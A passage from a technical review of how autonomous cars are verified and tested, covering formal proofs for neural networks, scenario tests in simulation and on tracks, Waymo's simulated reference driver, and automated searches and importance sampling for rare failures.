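Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. One was that a network never reports "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead, within stated ranges of distance and speed. Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks the property applied to, in just under eight hours. Another property, for a single network, was that if the other aircraft is far above or below and the previous advice was a weak left turn, the network either repeats that advice or reports "clear of conflict". After 11 hours, Reluplex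 found an input for which the network did neither. The lookup table gave different advice from the network for the same input, and simulations had already shown a discrepancy of this kind. The developers planned to retrain the network.

A further property failed on 35 networks, but this time the developers judged the networks' behavior acceptable. The property required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the other aircraft was distant and much slower. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, which sometimes gave "clear of conflict" the worst score, and nobody had allowed for that when writing the property. Katz and colleagues could prove or refute a specified property, but people still had to decide whether it was the right one to require.

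### From 300 neurons to driving networks

The tools have improved greatly. At the 2026 competition, three programs each solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems, including one on which Reluplex had run out of time, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. The table shows how the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, did on some of the other networks.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs that each problem covers | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
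|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Ranges of aircraft positions and speeds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | One image with slight changes to any pixels | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Indoor object recognition | 0.5–7.4 million | One scene with a tiny movement of the camera | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | One image with small changes to any pixels | 0 | 36 | 9 |
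| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | One photograph with changes to between one pixel and all of them | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Whether a proof succeeds evidently depends on the network's design and the range of inputs as well as on size. A slight change to one photograph leaves most of the neurons in the same state, so the program has few to split into separate cases. The problem sets also differ in difficulty, because the people who compiled the transformer problems had removed the easy ones.

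Results on large networks can therefore sound more impressive than they are. In the indoor scenes, a typical problem allows the camera to move by a hundredth of a millimetre. A proof for that range guarantees almost nothing about a robot that drives through the room. Nobody proved anything for traffic signs, the application closest to driving, but the 36 counterexamples are useful to a developer because each is an image that the network gets wrong.

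*Veriphi* (2026) tests its method on a model with 106 million parameters that plans cargo for Airbus's Beluga transport aircraft. The method proved the model robust to 5% changes in the inputs for four of ten sample problems. Companies rarely publish the size of the networks in their cars, but vision-language-action models often have several billion parameters, more than ten times as many as VGG16.

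Proofs about steering exist for much smaller networks. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, trained four, with between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLUs, to steer a simulated car at 20 mph. They recorded pairs of images from the same camera position, one in clear weather and one in fog, darkness or low sun, and blended them:

image(s) = clear + s × (degraded − clear), with s between 0 and 1

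The verifier then had one unknown number, s, to handle instead of thousands of pixels. It calculated how far the steering could drift from its value in clear conditions, for every value of s at once. On one of the two roads, this covered 133 camera positions and took minutes on a single graphics processor. One network's worst steering occurred between the recorded conditions, and a check of only those conditions would have passed it.

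Ghalan and colleagues call their method a complement to simulation, which seems right. An image halfway between clear air and dense fog does not necessarily look like thin fog. The bounds cover only the recorded positions. Whether a steering error takes the car out of its lane depends on how long the error lasts, and they fitted that duration to simulated drives. They had also tried a formula for fog that matched the simulator's images quite well, but gave it up because the network reacted much more strongly to the formula's fog than to the simulator's.

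The verification programs also need checking. ACT, another competitor, claimed to have proved all 200 of the vision transformer problems, but the people who compiled the problems had removed cases with known counterexamples, so false proofs there would be hard to detect. The organisers counted ten of ACT's answers on other problems as wrong, and one of the winner's. Ladner and colleagues say a long-term goal is to require every program to produce a proof that others can check.

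Most of these proofs also treat numbers as exact, while computers round them. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested tools that analyse the program code itself, including the rounding. The tools solved less than 10% of the problems on whole networks.

### Can anyone prove a whole car safe?

In *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*, Sifakis and Harel (2023) argue that only simulation and testing can realistically validate a complete autonomous system. Joseph Sifakis shared the 2007 Turing Award for model checking, a method of proving properties of hardware and software. A proof about the whole system would need a model of everything the car interacts with. Road users come and go, their behaviour is uncertain, and the car sees only part of its surroundings through ambiguous signals. Sifakis and Harel know of no adequate way to model all this.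 They don't regard current testing as adequate either, because its theory also relies on models and on clear criteria for success.

The case for proof is strongest for individual parts of the car. A planner works with positions and speeds, so engineers can state precisely what it must do, as RSS does for following distance. Automatic tools can verify small controllers such as the ACAS Xu networks, as well as simple run-time monitors like the one Koopman and Wagner recommend. Sifakis and Harel leave room for such proofs by recommending hybrid designs that combine learned components with model-based ones, and they expect developers to rely more on checks during operation.

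Proving that one part of the system is correct also makes the remaining tests more specific. If engineers have proved that the planner keeps a safe distance, the car can run into the one ahead only if one of the proof's assumptions is false. They can test those assumptions separately by measuring how often the sensors misjudge a speed, how well the brakes work on wet roads and how often other drivers brake harder than 8 m/s². When they update the planner, they can repeat the proof instead of driving all the test miles again. They may still need to recheck the sensor data, because a car that drives differently gives its sensors different views.

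Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues doubt that simulation can validate the whole car. Suppose a simulator correctly predicts the crash rate of one version of the software, but a new version makes a strange manoeuvre once in a hundred million cases and confuses human drivers into crashing. The simulator may not model this reaction, and its accuracy on the old version would not reveal the omission. RSS has a similar weakness, since a confused driver might brake harder than the formula allows. Both approaches need a model of how people react, but the one in RSS includes a few numbers that anyone can read and dispute, while a simulator's is spread throughout its software.

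## Scenario tests in simulation and on the test track

In a scenario test, engineers choose a sequence of events, run it in a simulator or on a closed track, and check how the car responds. Each test covers only one sequence but can exercise most or all of the car, whereas a mathematical proof can cover every input to one part of it.

### From a sentence to a single run

*Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (2018) describes scenarios at three levels of detail. A *functional* scenario is a description in words, such as "an automated car is driving in its motorway lane when a car from the next lane cuts in ahead of it". A *logical* scenario expresses the description as parameters, each with a range of values. A *concrete* scenario has a single value from each range, so a simulator or a test driver can carry it out.

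*Toward Generating Sufficiently Valid Test Case Results* (Steimle, Weber and Maurer, 2021) works through a cut-in with the concrete values below. The ranges are illustrative.

| Parameter | Logical scenario | Concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the automated car | 80–130 km/h | 120 km/h |
| Speed of the other car | 60–150 km/h | 130 km/h |
| Gap when the other car starts to change lanes | 5–50 m | 20 m |

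This concrete scenario is mild because the other car is faster and pulls away. The same sentence also describes a scenario in which the other car travels at 90 km/h and the gap closes in 2.4 seconds unless someone brakes or steers.

A concrete scenario does not specify how the automated car responds. Engineers turn it into a test case by adding pass/fail criteria, as *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) explains. Steimle and colleagues use the simple criterion that the distance between the car and every other object must stay above zero.

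The values can come from real traffic. *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021) contains concrete scenarios from recorded motorway driving, for use with the UN regulation on automated lane-keeping systems. *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches* (2021) describes how engineers can also assign a recorded event to a logical scenario if all the event's values lie within the scenario's ranges. If an event fits none of the existing scenarios, engineers need a new one.

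*Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) identifies mismatches between the written description of an operational design domain and the parameters used to represent it as a major source of gaps in specifications. For example, engineers might represent "rain" in millimetres per hour, which leaves out the spray from a lorry that has just cut in. That spray may blind a camera more than the rain does.

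### Ten billion runs

A realistic cut-in has more than three parameters. If there are ten, including the light, the wetness of the road and how hard the other car brakes afterwards, and engineers try ten values of each, they need 10¹⁰ (ten billion) runs. At ten seconds per run, one computer working in real time would take about 3,200 years, and a thousand computers would take about three. Engineers would have to repeat all the runs after a software update.

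Published estimates are even larger. Steimle and colleagues cite Amersbach's calculation of 10³¹ test cases for one set of scenarios, which his method reduced to 120 million. Another team calculated 1.8 × 10³⁷ for an overtaking assistance system. Steimle and colleagues warn that such figures depend on many assumptions, including how finely engineers divide each range.

Pairwise selection is a common way to reduce the number of runs. It includes every pair of values from different parameters in at least one run. At least one run must combine a wet road with a 5-metre gap, for instance, and at least one must combine darkness with hard braking. The example has 4,500 such pairs, but each run covers 45 of them, so a small set of runs is enough. Any two parameters have 100 combinations of values, so the engineers need at least 100 runs, and a known mathematical construction covers every pair in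 121.

Pairwise selection leaves out most combinations of three or more values. It could miss a crash that happens only when the gap is 5 metres, the road is wet and the other car brakes straight after cutting in. The example has 120,000 combinations of three values, and 121 runs can contain at most 14,520 of them, or 12%. For combinations of four values, the limit is 1.2%. Engineers can instead require every combination of three, as Klück and colleagues did in the experiment that NIST cites, but in this example they would need at least 1,000 runs. Pairwise selection also does not test values between the chosen ones or account for how often each combination occurs on the road.

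### What is real on each test bench

A test bench is the equipment on which engineers run a test case. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) defines four kinds of "in-the-loop" bench, which engineers use before testing on a closed track.

| Bench | What is real | What is artificial |
|---|---|---|
| Model in the loop | Nothing; even the driving logic is still a model | Everything |
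| Software in the loop | The driving software | The car, its sensors, the road and the traffic |
| Hardware in the loop | The software and some hardware, such as the car's control computer | Usually the car's motion, the road and the traffic |
| Vehicle in the loop | The whole car | Some or all of the traffic and surroundings |
| Closed track | The car, the road and the weather | Often the other road users, in the form of dummies |

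The labels are only a rough guide. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that two benches of the same kind can simulate different parts, so a test report should describe each part separately. Steimle and colleagues grade each part as real, simulated or emulated. An *emulated* part is physical but stands in for something else, such as a car-shaped balloon, a sprinkler that makes rain or a robot that turns the steering wheel. The distinction matters when testing sensors because a balloon may not reflect radar the way a real car does.

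Engineers can use simulated test benches before a prototype exists, run them faster than real time and simulate crashes without hurting anyone. Physical tests are slower and more expensive, but they include effects that nobody thought to simulate. Steimle and colleagues propose a way to choose the cheapest test bench that is accurate enough. They illustrate it with the cut-in scenario and the control computer of a Level 3 motorway system, using invented values for accuracy and cost.

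1. They rule out benches that cannot run the thing under test. They want to test the real control computer, which excludes the software-in-the-loop bench and leaves a hardware bench and a test vehicle.
2. They predict what the car will do and check which models are accurate enough. They expect it to brake gently and stay in its lane, with a sideways acceleration of no more than 0.5 m/s². The hardware bench has a simple model of the car's motion, valid up to 3 m/s² sideways, and a more complex one, valid up to 8. Both are good enough.
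3. They combine the suitable parts into complete configurations. There are three: the hardware bench with either model, and the test vehicle.
4. They give each configuration a cost. The simple model scores 3, the complex model 4 and the test vehicle 8.
5. They select the cheapest, which is the hardware bench with the simple model.
6. They run the test.
7. They check whether any model left its valid range. The car has swerved into the next lane instead of braking, with a sideways acceleration of 3.5 m/s². The simple model is invalid there, so they discard the result, whether the car crashed or not.
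8. They correct the prediction and return to step 2, which now leads them to the complex model.

The check in step 7 is the most valuable part of the method. Engineers choose a model for the behaviour they expect, so a simulation tends to be least reliable when the car does something surprising, which is also when they most need an accurate result. But the method depends on knowing each model's valid range. There is no accepted way to measure that range for most sensor models, so Steimle and colleagues rely on expert judgement for now.

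### Deciding whether the car passed

"No collision" is an inadequate criterion for passing a test, partly because a car that never moves will meet it. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, distinguish two kinds of wrong verdict. One is *false acceptance*, in which the car passes without having shown any skill. Suppose the car joins a main road at the same speed as an approaching vehicle, and they collide only if both are within five metres of the merge point at once. If their distances from that point differ by more than ten metres, the car will pass even if it ignores the other vehicle.

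In a *false rejection*, the car fails a test that it could not have passed. Li and colleagues argue that many tests advertised as "critical" produce false rejections, because their designers make the other vehicles increasingly aggressive without checking what the tested car can physically do. They cite an analysis of 192 accidents from AV-Fuzzer, a program that searches for dangerous scenarios. The analysis found the other vehicles at fault in 151 of them (79%). In another experiment, where vehicles were placed at random and moved at constant speed, the other vehicles caused all 1,109 accidents.

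These figures count only crashes the car is blamed for, though, and a good driver can avoid many crashes that somebody else is about to cause. Li and colleagues would not hold the car responsible if another vehicle ran a stop sign and hit it. That is a fair way to look for software defects, but people do run stop signs, and passengers would want the car to brake when that happens.

Testers can judge such cases with a human reference model, which means putting a simulated driver into the same scenario and comparing the outcomes. In the earlier cut-in at 90 km/h, a hypothetical driver who responds after one second and then brakes at 7 m/s² gets 8.3 metres closer to the other car before braking, and another 5 metres closer while slowing to its speed. With a gap of 20 metres, this driver avoids the crash, so the automated car should too. With a gap of 10 metres, the driver hits the other car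 at a relative speed of about 24 km/h, so a fair test can only require the automated car to hit it no harder.

Whether the car passes depends on the assumptions about the driver. If the assumed driver takes a second and a half to respond, the smallest gap at which that driver could avoid a crash rises from about 13 metres to more than 17. The car is then allowed to crash in any scenario with a gap between those two distances without failing the test.

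### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, described comparing its system with a simulated driver in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020). *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) explains the method in detail and calls the simulated driver NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". This driver is never drunk or tired and always watches the danger, which no human does all the time because everybody glances away from the road.

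Waymo based NIEON's response times and manoeuvres on data from human drivers. In each scenario, Waymo simulates braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, and counts only the best result. This gives NIEON another advantage over people, who have to choose before they know the outcome.

The tests cover conflicts that another road user starts, for instance by changing lanes suddenly or running a red light at high speed. They leave out faults in the car itself, such as a broken sensor, which Waymo tests separately. Its engineers collect scenarios from human crashes and near-crashes, from their own test driving and from expert knowledge of the area where the cars will drive. They group the scenarios by type of conflict and type of road user. In each group, the software has to do at least as well as NIEON, measured by collisions and by the risk of serious injury, so good results with cars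 cannot make up for poor results with cyclists. The software may still do worse than NIEON in individual scenarios.

Waymo has to finish the tests within several weeks of choosing a software version, so it runs most of them in simulation. It has mainly replayed sensor data recorded on a test track, which preserves the noise of real sensors. It has gradually added more simulated sensor data for situations that are hard to stage. Engineers then use track tests to check the simulation results.

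In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (2021), Waymo researchers Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues reconstructed 72 fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. They replaced one human driver at a time with Waymo's software, which made 91 simulations. In 52 of these, the software replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and no crash occurred. This is unsurprising, since the software does not reproduce human behavior such as drunk driving or speeding through red lights. In the other 39, it replaced the driver who had to respond, and it prevented 82% of the crashes and made another 10% less severe. In the remaining 8%, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind, as in the original crash.

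In a later study that Kusano and colleagues cite, replacing the responding driver with NIEON in reconstructed fatal crashes prevented 84% of the serious injury risk. This makes NIEON, which models a driver who is always sober and attentive, a demanding benchmark.

Waymo built the software, the simulator and the reference driver, and its staff reported the results, so outsiders have limited ways to check them. The sample of fatal crashes is also biased in the software's favour, because it includes only situations in which people failed and none that people handle easily but the software might not, such as a police officer raising a hand.

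### Whether passing a hard test implies passing an easy one

Testers cannot run every scenario, so they often concentrate on the hardest ones and assume that a car that passes them will also pass the rest. Li and colleagues call driving software *rational* if this assumption is true of it. They define one test as harder than another if it leaves the car fewer safe ways to respond.

Suppose a car is stopped ten metres before a merge point and can accelerate at 2 m/s². It reaches the point in 3.2 seconds, at 6.3 m/s. In that time, a vehicle travelling at 50 km/h on the main road covers 44 metres. If a stationary vehicle is blocking the road beyond the merge point, the car also needs about five metres to stop, braking at 4 m/s². The hardest test in which the car can safely go first therefore has the approaching vehicle 44 metres away and the stationary one five metres beyond the merge point.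 If the approaching vehicle is any closer, the car should wait. Rational software that goes first safely when the approaching vehicle is 44 metres away will also be safe when it is 60 metres away.

Li and colleagues tested four modular driving programs (Apollo, Autoware, Carla and LGSVL) and four end-to-end networks (InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive), all open, on simulated merges, lane changes and two kinds of intersection. Apollo and the four networks were not rational. Apollo waited needlessly in 12.7% of the merges, and it failed lane changes after passing harder ones in 3.9% of the tests. The networks had unsafe failures of this second kind in 1.7% to 7.3% of the tests in the scenario types where they occurred. In one merge, LMDrive went ahead of a vehicle that was 35 metres away. When a second vehicle was added behind it, at 45 metres, LMDrive waited for both, although the second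 vehicle should have made no difference.

Many more failures occurred near the boundary between waiting and going, where the programs overestimated how quickly the car could cross. Transfuser failed this way in 71.5% of its tests at intersections with yield signs.

Testers also assume that a car which completes a manoeuvre would complete it if started from any point along the way, a property Li and colleagues call *determinacy*. A car braking from 30 m/s passes through 27.5 m/s, so if it stops successfully, it should also be able to start at 27.5 m/s and stop within the distance that remained at that point. When they started the Apollo driving program at 27.5 m/s, it needed 26 metres more than that distance. Seven of the eight programs lacked determinacy in braking, and all eight lacked it in acceleration. At an intersection, the Carla program crossed safely ahead of another vehicle, but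 when Li and colleagues restarted it partway through the same manoeuvre, it accelerated less and crashed.

The restarts may explain some of this, because a driving program often keeps a memory of the last few seconds, and a program that starts in the middle of a manoeuvre has none. But many simulated tests also start with the car already moving, so they have the same problem.

The results come from open programs, several of them research prototypes, so they do not establish how commercial robotaxis behave. But they show that developers cannot assume rationality or determinacy. Li and colleagues conclude that strong safety guarantees are impossible until developers design for both properties, and find it hard to see how anyone could do that for an end-to-end network.

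### Checking the simulator

An inaccurate simulator can let a car pass tests that it would fail on the road, or it can produce failures that would never happen there, which wastes engineers' time. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite evidence of both problems. Failures found in simulation have only partly carried over to physical vehicles, and different simulators have given different results for the same driver-assistance system. Some simulators even give different results when engineers repeat the same run.

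The most direct way to check a simulator is to run the same test cases in simulation and on a track. Steimle and colleagues report that experts usually compare the two sets of graphs by eye, which produces no objective measure of agreement. They also describe a study in which Antkiewicz and colleagues ran six scenarios in four ways: on a closed course with real road users, on a closed course with robotic dummies, on a closed course with virtual traffic, and entirely in simulation. Antkiewicz and colleagues compared the four methods for realism, cost, accuracy and other qualities, and recommended a mixture. Six scenarios are enough to reveal practical strengths and weaknesses, but too few to establish how often a simulator produces the wrong test result.

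A high rate of agreement between simulation and track tests can mislead, even over many test cases. Suppose engineers run 200 cases both in simulation and on the track, and the car fails two of them on the track. A simulator that never produces a failure would agree with the track in 198 cases, or 99%, but would be useless for predicting failures. Engineers should therefore report separately what share of the track failures the simulator reproduced. They need many track failures to estimate that share precisely, which is difficult because a good car rarely fails.

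Lambertenghi and colleagues examined 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality. Of these, 94% measured the gap or validated a way of reducing it. But only 61 measured more than one of sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle motion and safety outcomes. Comparing only images can show that a simulator's pictures resemble real ones, but not that the car brakes at the same moment in simulation and in reality. Even using several kinds of measure does not establish which differences change a test's result.

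Track tests also cannot reproduce the scenarios for which engineers most need a simulator. Engineers can stage a gentle cut-in with a real car and a harder one with a balloon car, but not a 20-vehicle pile-up in fog. For the pile-up, they have to assume that a simulator that was accurate in the mild cases is still accurate in the extreme one.

### Simulators that learn

Developers increasingly build simulators from recorded data. One technique, 3D Gaussian splatting, turns camera recordings of a street into a cloud of small coloured blobs that a program can render from new angles. The results can look far more realistic than a street modelled by hand. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) reports the views of practitioners from several companies, who said that such methods still have trouble with materials, reflections and objects that change shape. They judged a simulator's fidelity by its purpose.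 For example, a wrong reflection on a wet road might not matter in a test of the planner but might invalidate a test of the cameras.

Other systems generate the behaviour of road users. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) presents one called CrashSim and compares it with recorded crashes. In the real crashes, drivers braked harder and harder as the collision approached. Vehicles from two other generators, LD-scene and Strive, mostly kept accelerating into the conflict. A car that fails against such vehicles may have failed in a situation that hardly ever occurs on the road. In its developers' own comparison, CrashSim reproduced the braking, but more realistic opponents alone do not make the test verdicts correct.

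Learned simulators have the same problems as other learned components. If developers train the simulator and the car's perception network on the same recordings, both can fail on the same cases. For example, if the recordings contain nobody on crutches, the simulator may never generate such a person, so the test will not reveal whether the network would miss one.

Engineers can compare a learned simulator with recordings held back from its training, but a recording shows only what happened on that drive. If the new software brakes earlier than the recorded car did, the simulator has to generate the view from the new position and the reaction of the driver behind, and engineers have no recording of either for comparison.

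### What scenario coverage can claim

Tahir and Alexander (2021) explain in *Coverage based testing for V&V and Safety Assurance of Self-driving Autonomous Vehicles* that the possible inputs are effectively infinite, so testers use a coverage criterion to help them choose among inputs and decide when to stop. Coverage is always a share of something that people have defined. The 121 runs in the earlier example cover 100% of pairs but only one in 83 million of the ten billion combinations. Li and colleagues note that the ten maps supplied with CARLA, a widely used simulator, have only two roundabouts between them, so even a test of every road would include just those two.

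Tests can also cover less than the number of scenarios suggests. DoppelTest, another test generator, produced 330 scenarios, of which 52 ended in accidents. Li and colleagues report that only four of the 52 were distinct, and that the rest repeated those four with changes that should not have affected the car.

Coverage can show only that a particular version of the software met stated criteria in a stated set of scenarios, on a test setup of known accuracy. It does not give a crash rate, which also depends on how often each scenario occurs. Suppose a car crashes in 1% of simulated cut-ins with a very short gap. If it meets such a cut-in every 1,000 miles, it will crash on average once in 100,000 miles, but if it meets one every 100,000 miles, it will crash once in ten million. Waymo's scenarios do not include these frequencies, and Kusano and colleagues do not use the scenarios to estimate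 a crash rate.

The figure also excludes scenarios that are missing from the catalogue. Kusano and colleagues argue that Waymo's database converges on a representative set for each operational design domain, because its engineers keep adding scenarios and have more than ten years of road testing to draw on. A decline in how often new kinds of conflict turn up would support this argument, but only for places where the cars have driven and for events that somebody recognised as new.

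## Automated searches for rare failures

In an automated search, a program chooses the events in a simulation to find dangerous situations that a scenario catalogue lacks. Some searches also estimate how often failures would happen on the road. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) distinguishes three aims: finding any failure (falsification), finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure.

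Suppose a car has two undiscovered faults. One causes a crash when a lorry sheds its load just ahead, which happens once in a billion miles. The other causes a crash when a cyclist swerves in low sun, which happens once in ten million miles. Falsification might stop after finding the lorry crash. A search for the most likely failure should find the cyclist crash. Only a probability estimate would show that the two faults together cause about ten crashes in 100 million miles, which is the figure a regulator needs. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues that a good estimate serves all three aims, because the program finds failures while making the estimate and can then pick out the most likely one.

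### Finding any failure

In search-based testing, a program repeatedly proposes a scenario, runs it in a simulator, scores how close the car came to a collision, and uses the score to propose a more dangerous scenario. For example, when another vehicle cuts in front of the car, the two might at first stay at least 12 metres apart. Shortening the initial gap on its own brings them within 5 metres, and moving the cut-in to a bend on its own brings them within 7 metres. When the program combines the two changes, the vehicles collide.

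The score matters because a pass-or-fail result would give the program no guidance until the first crash. The score helps less with faults that give no warning, and extrapolating from near misses has the same weakness.

*Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (2020) lists several ways to improve the proposals, including genetic algorithms, which imitate evolution by altering and recombining the best scenarios so far. Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues (2026) use a genetic algorithm in their tool EVITA, described in *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles*. Most searches surround the tested car with vehicles that follow a script or a simple model, but EVITA runs the driving software in every vehicle. In the paper's opening example, an automated car avoids a scripted vehicle, but when both cars are automated and keep the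 same starting points and destinations as before, they react to each other and collide.

EVITA starts with ten random scenarios and changes them by moving vehicles up to 50 metres, changing their speeds or destinations, adding or removing vehicles, altering the traffic lights, and swapping vehicles between scenarios. It rejects invalid results, such as scenarios in which two vehicles start too close together to avoid a crash. It gives higher scores to scenarios that contain few vehicles and in which vehicles change their plans often, and in new ways, because of something around them. The score does not use the distance to a collision.

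In tests of the Apollo driving program, EVITA produced 53 collisions of 14 types, while the older tool DoppelTest produced 30 collisions of four types. Cavaleri and colleagues define a type by the part of the car that was hit, the relative speed and the angle. This is a reasonable way to avoid counting the same crash repeatedly, but one fault can produce several types. The speed bands are 10 km/h wide, so a fault that causes impacts at 19 and 21 km/h counts as two types.

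Cavaleri and colleagues conclude that more varied interactions lead to more varied collisions. Their results with another driving program, on motorways and suburban roads, fit this explanation. On Apollo, however, DoppelTest produced slightly more varied interactions than EVITA but found fewer types of collision, so something else must have contributed to EVITA's advantage there.

### Finding the most likely failure

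A search that controls the other vehicles can nearly always cause a crash, for instance by making an oncoming car swerve at the last moment. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) therefore searches for the most probable sequence of events that ends in failure.

They treat testing as a decision problem in which the tester is the player. At each time step the tester chooses a disturbance, such as a gust of wind or another pilot's turn, and the simulator works out how the system under test responds. A reinforcement learning program, which learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, plays the tester's part. The rewards are:

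- a fixed bonus if the simulation ends in a failure;
- −d if it ends without one, where d is the closest distance the vehicles reached;
- log p at every earlier step, where p is the probability (strictly, the probability density) of the chosen disturbance.

Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so the total reward is highest for the most likely route to a failure. A crash that needs one manoeuvre with a probability of one in a billion scores −20.7 before the bonus. A crash that needs three events, each with a probability of one in a hundred, scores −13.8, so the program ranks it higher.

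Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, the family of collision-avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu for uncrewed aircraft. They tested the version that tells airline pilots to climb or descend. They had only the compiled program and could not see its internal state, so their search controlled the simulator through the seeds of its random number generator. Replaying the same seeds returned the simulation to the same point, where the search could try new ones.

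A failure meant that two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. The search found failures in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 encounters between three. Ordinary random simulation, given the same computing time on two-aircraft encounters, found none. The search steered towards failures, so the 18% does not measure risk. In about six million ordinary simulations based on the same model of air traffic, a later version of ACAS X had a near collision in about one encounter in 5,700.

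One kind of failure involved three aircraft. The system coordinates aircraft in pairs, assigning one to climb and the other to descend. In rare cases all three aircraft received conflicting messages, and the system then gave all three the same climb rate to follow, so they came closer together without separating vertically. The developers already knew about this problem, so the finding was less useful to them, but it is good evidence that the search can find real faults.

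Lee and colleagues also adapted the method to compare two systems, which is useful for regression testing. They ran ACAS X and its predecessor, TCAS, side by side and rewarded the search for making one fail while the other stayed safe. From 2,700 starting positions, they found 28 near collisions that occurred only with ACAS X and 39 that occurred only with TCAS. Many of these were variations on the same encounter, so it is fairer to count the starting positions that led to them. There were ten for ACAS X and 22 for TCAS, which favours ACAS X more strongly.

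### Estimating how often failures occur

Testers can estimate a car's probability of failure, p, by running n random simulations. The relative standard error of the estimate is √((1 − p) / (np)), which for rare failures is almost exactly one divided by the square root of the expected number of failures. If a car fails in one simulation in a million, a relative standard error of 10% therefore requires 100 million runs, with 100 expected failures.

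Importance sampling makes dangerous events more common in the simulation and corrects for this afterwards, much as a tester who drives too often on rainy nights can count each failure there as a fraction of one. Each run x gets a weight:

W(x) = P(x) / q(x)

Here p(x) is the run's probability in ordinary traffic, and q(x) is its probability in the altered traffic. The estimate is the sum of the weights of the failed runs divided by the total number of runs.

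If the car fails in one altered run in ten and all the failures have the same weight, that weight is 10⁻⁶ / 0.1, or 10⁻⁵. Setting the relative error, √(0.9 / (0.1n)), equal to 10% gives n = 900, so the testers need 900 runs instead of 100 million. About 90 of the 900 runs fail, and 90 × 10⁻⁵ / 900 gives the correct failure rate, one in a million.

Equal weights are an ideal, however, and the estimate can be badly wrong without them. Suppose half of the car's failures follow reckless cut-ins, which the testers have made common, and the other half have a cause the testers did not think of, which remains as rare as in ordinary traffic. The chance of seeing even one of the unexpected failures in 900 runs is about one in 2,200. The testers will almost certainly report half the true failure rate, with a misleadingly small standard error.

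This estimate is still unbiased, meaning it is correct on average over many repetitions of the whole experiment. In the rare repetition that includes an unexpected failure, that failure has a weight of about 1, and the estimate is over a thousand times too high. This balances the many estimates that are too low, but a team that runs the experiment once will probably get one of the low ones.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) apply importance sampling to software agents in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. They test it on events as rare as one in a billion, for which they had independent estimates to check against.

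### Training the traffic

Choosing how to alter the traffic is the difficult part, because a run's weight is the product of the ratios for every vehicle's manoeuvres, and altering many of them makes the weights very unequal. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Nature, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues altered only one vehicle at a time, and only at critical moments. They used a formula to identify the most dangerous nearby vehicle and its most dangerous manoeuvre, and a neural network to set the probability that the vehicle would carry it out. All the other vehicles drove as people do in recorded traffic.

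Feng and colleagues trained the network to make the estimate of the crash rate as precise as possible, not to cause as many crashes as possible. The reward was zero for a run without a crash and negative for a run with one, and the penalty grew with the run's weight. The network therefore learned to avoid the rare, heavily weighted crashes that make an estimate unstable.

Ordinary reinforcement learning failed at a simpler task of this kind, in which a network controlled eight cars and was trained to make the tested car crash. At most moments in traffic, nothing the other cars do can cause a crash, so the training data contained hardly any useful information. "Dense" reinforcement learning discards those moments and joins the rest. This removed 99.3% of the time steps, and the network then learned to cause crashes.

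A network that generates its own training data might also stop producing crashes that are hard to evaluate, which would make the car look safer than it is. Feng and colleagues observed such underestimates of risk and avoided them by collecting the data with a fixed rule, under which the chosen vehicle made its dangerous manoeuvre 1% of the time.

The table shows how many tests they needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, at 90% confidence.

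| Test | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane motorway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane motorway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car on a motorway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

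The evidence for a roughly thousandfold speed-up is good. On the 400-metre motorway, Feng and colleagues also ran 234 million tests in ordinary traffic, and the two crash rates agreed. But at the rate they report, those tests would have produced only about 37 crashes, so an error of about 25% could have gone undetected. The number of tests also excludes the computing needed to train the traffic, which was done on a cluster of 500 processor cores. A developer can reuse the trained traffic to test several versions of the software. Without changes, it also made testing a second driving model about a thousand times faster.

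The figure of a hundred thousand needs more caution. For the track tests, Feng and colleagues ran the open driving software Autoware in a real Lincoln car and surrounded the car with virtual traffic. To keep the number of laps manageable, they used a simplified model of how people drive, so the larger speed-ups apply only to that model. Nobody drove the 25 million ordinary laps for comparison, which would have totalled 100 million kilometres on the 4-kilometre track. The car received the virtual vehicles' positions by radio, so the tests covered its planning and control but not its ability to detect other vehicles.

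### How good the simulated traffic has to be

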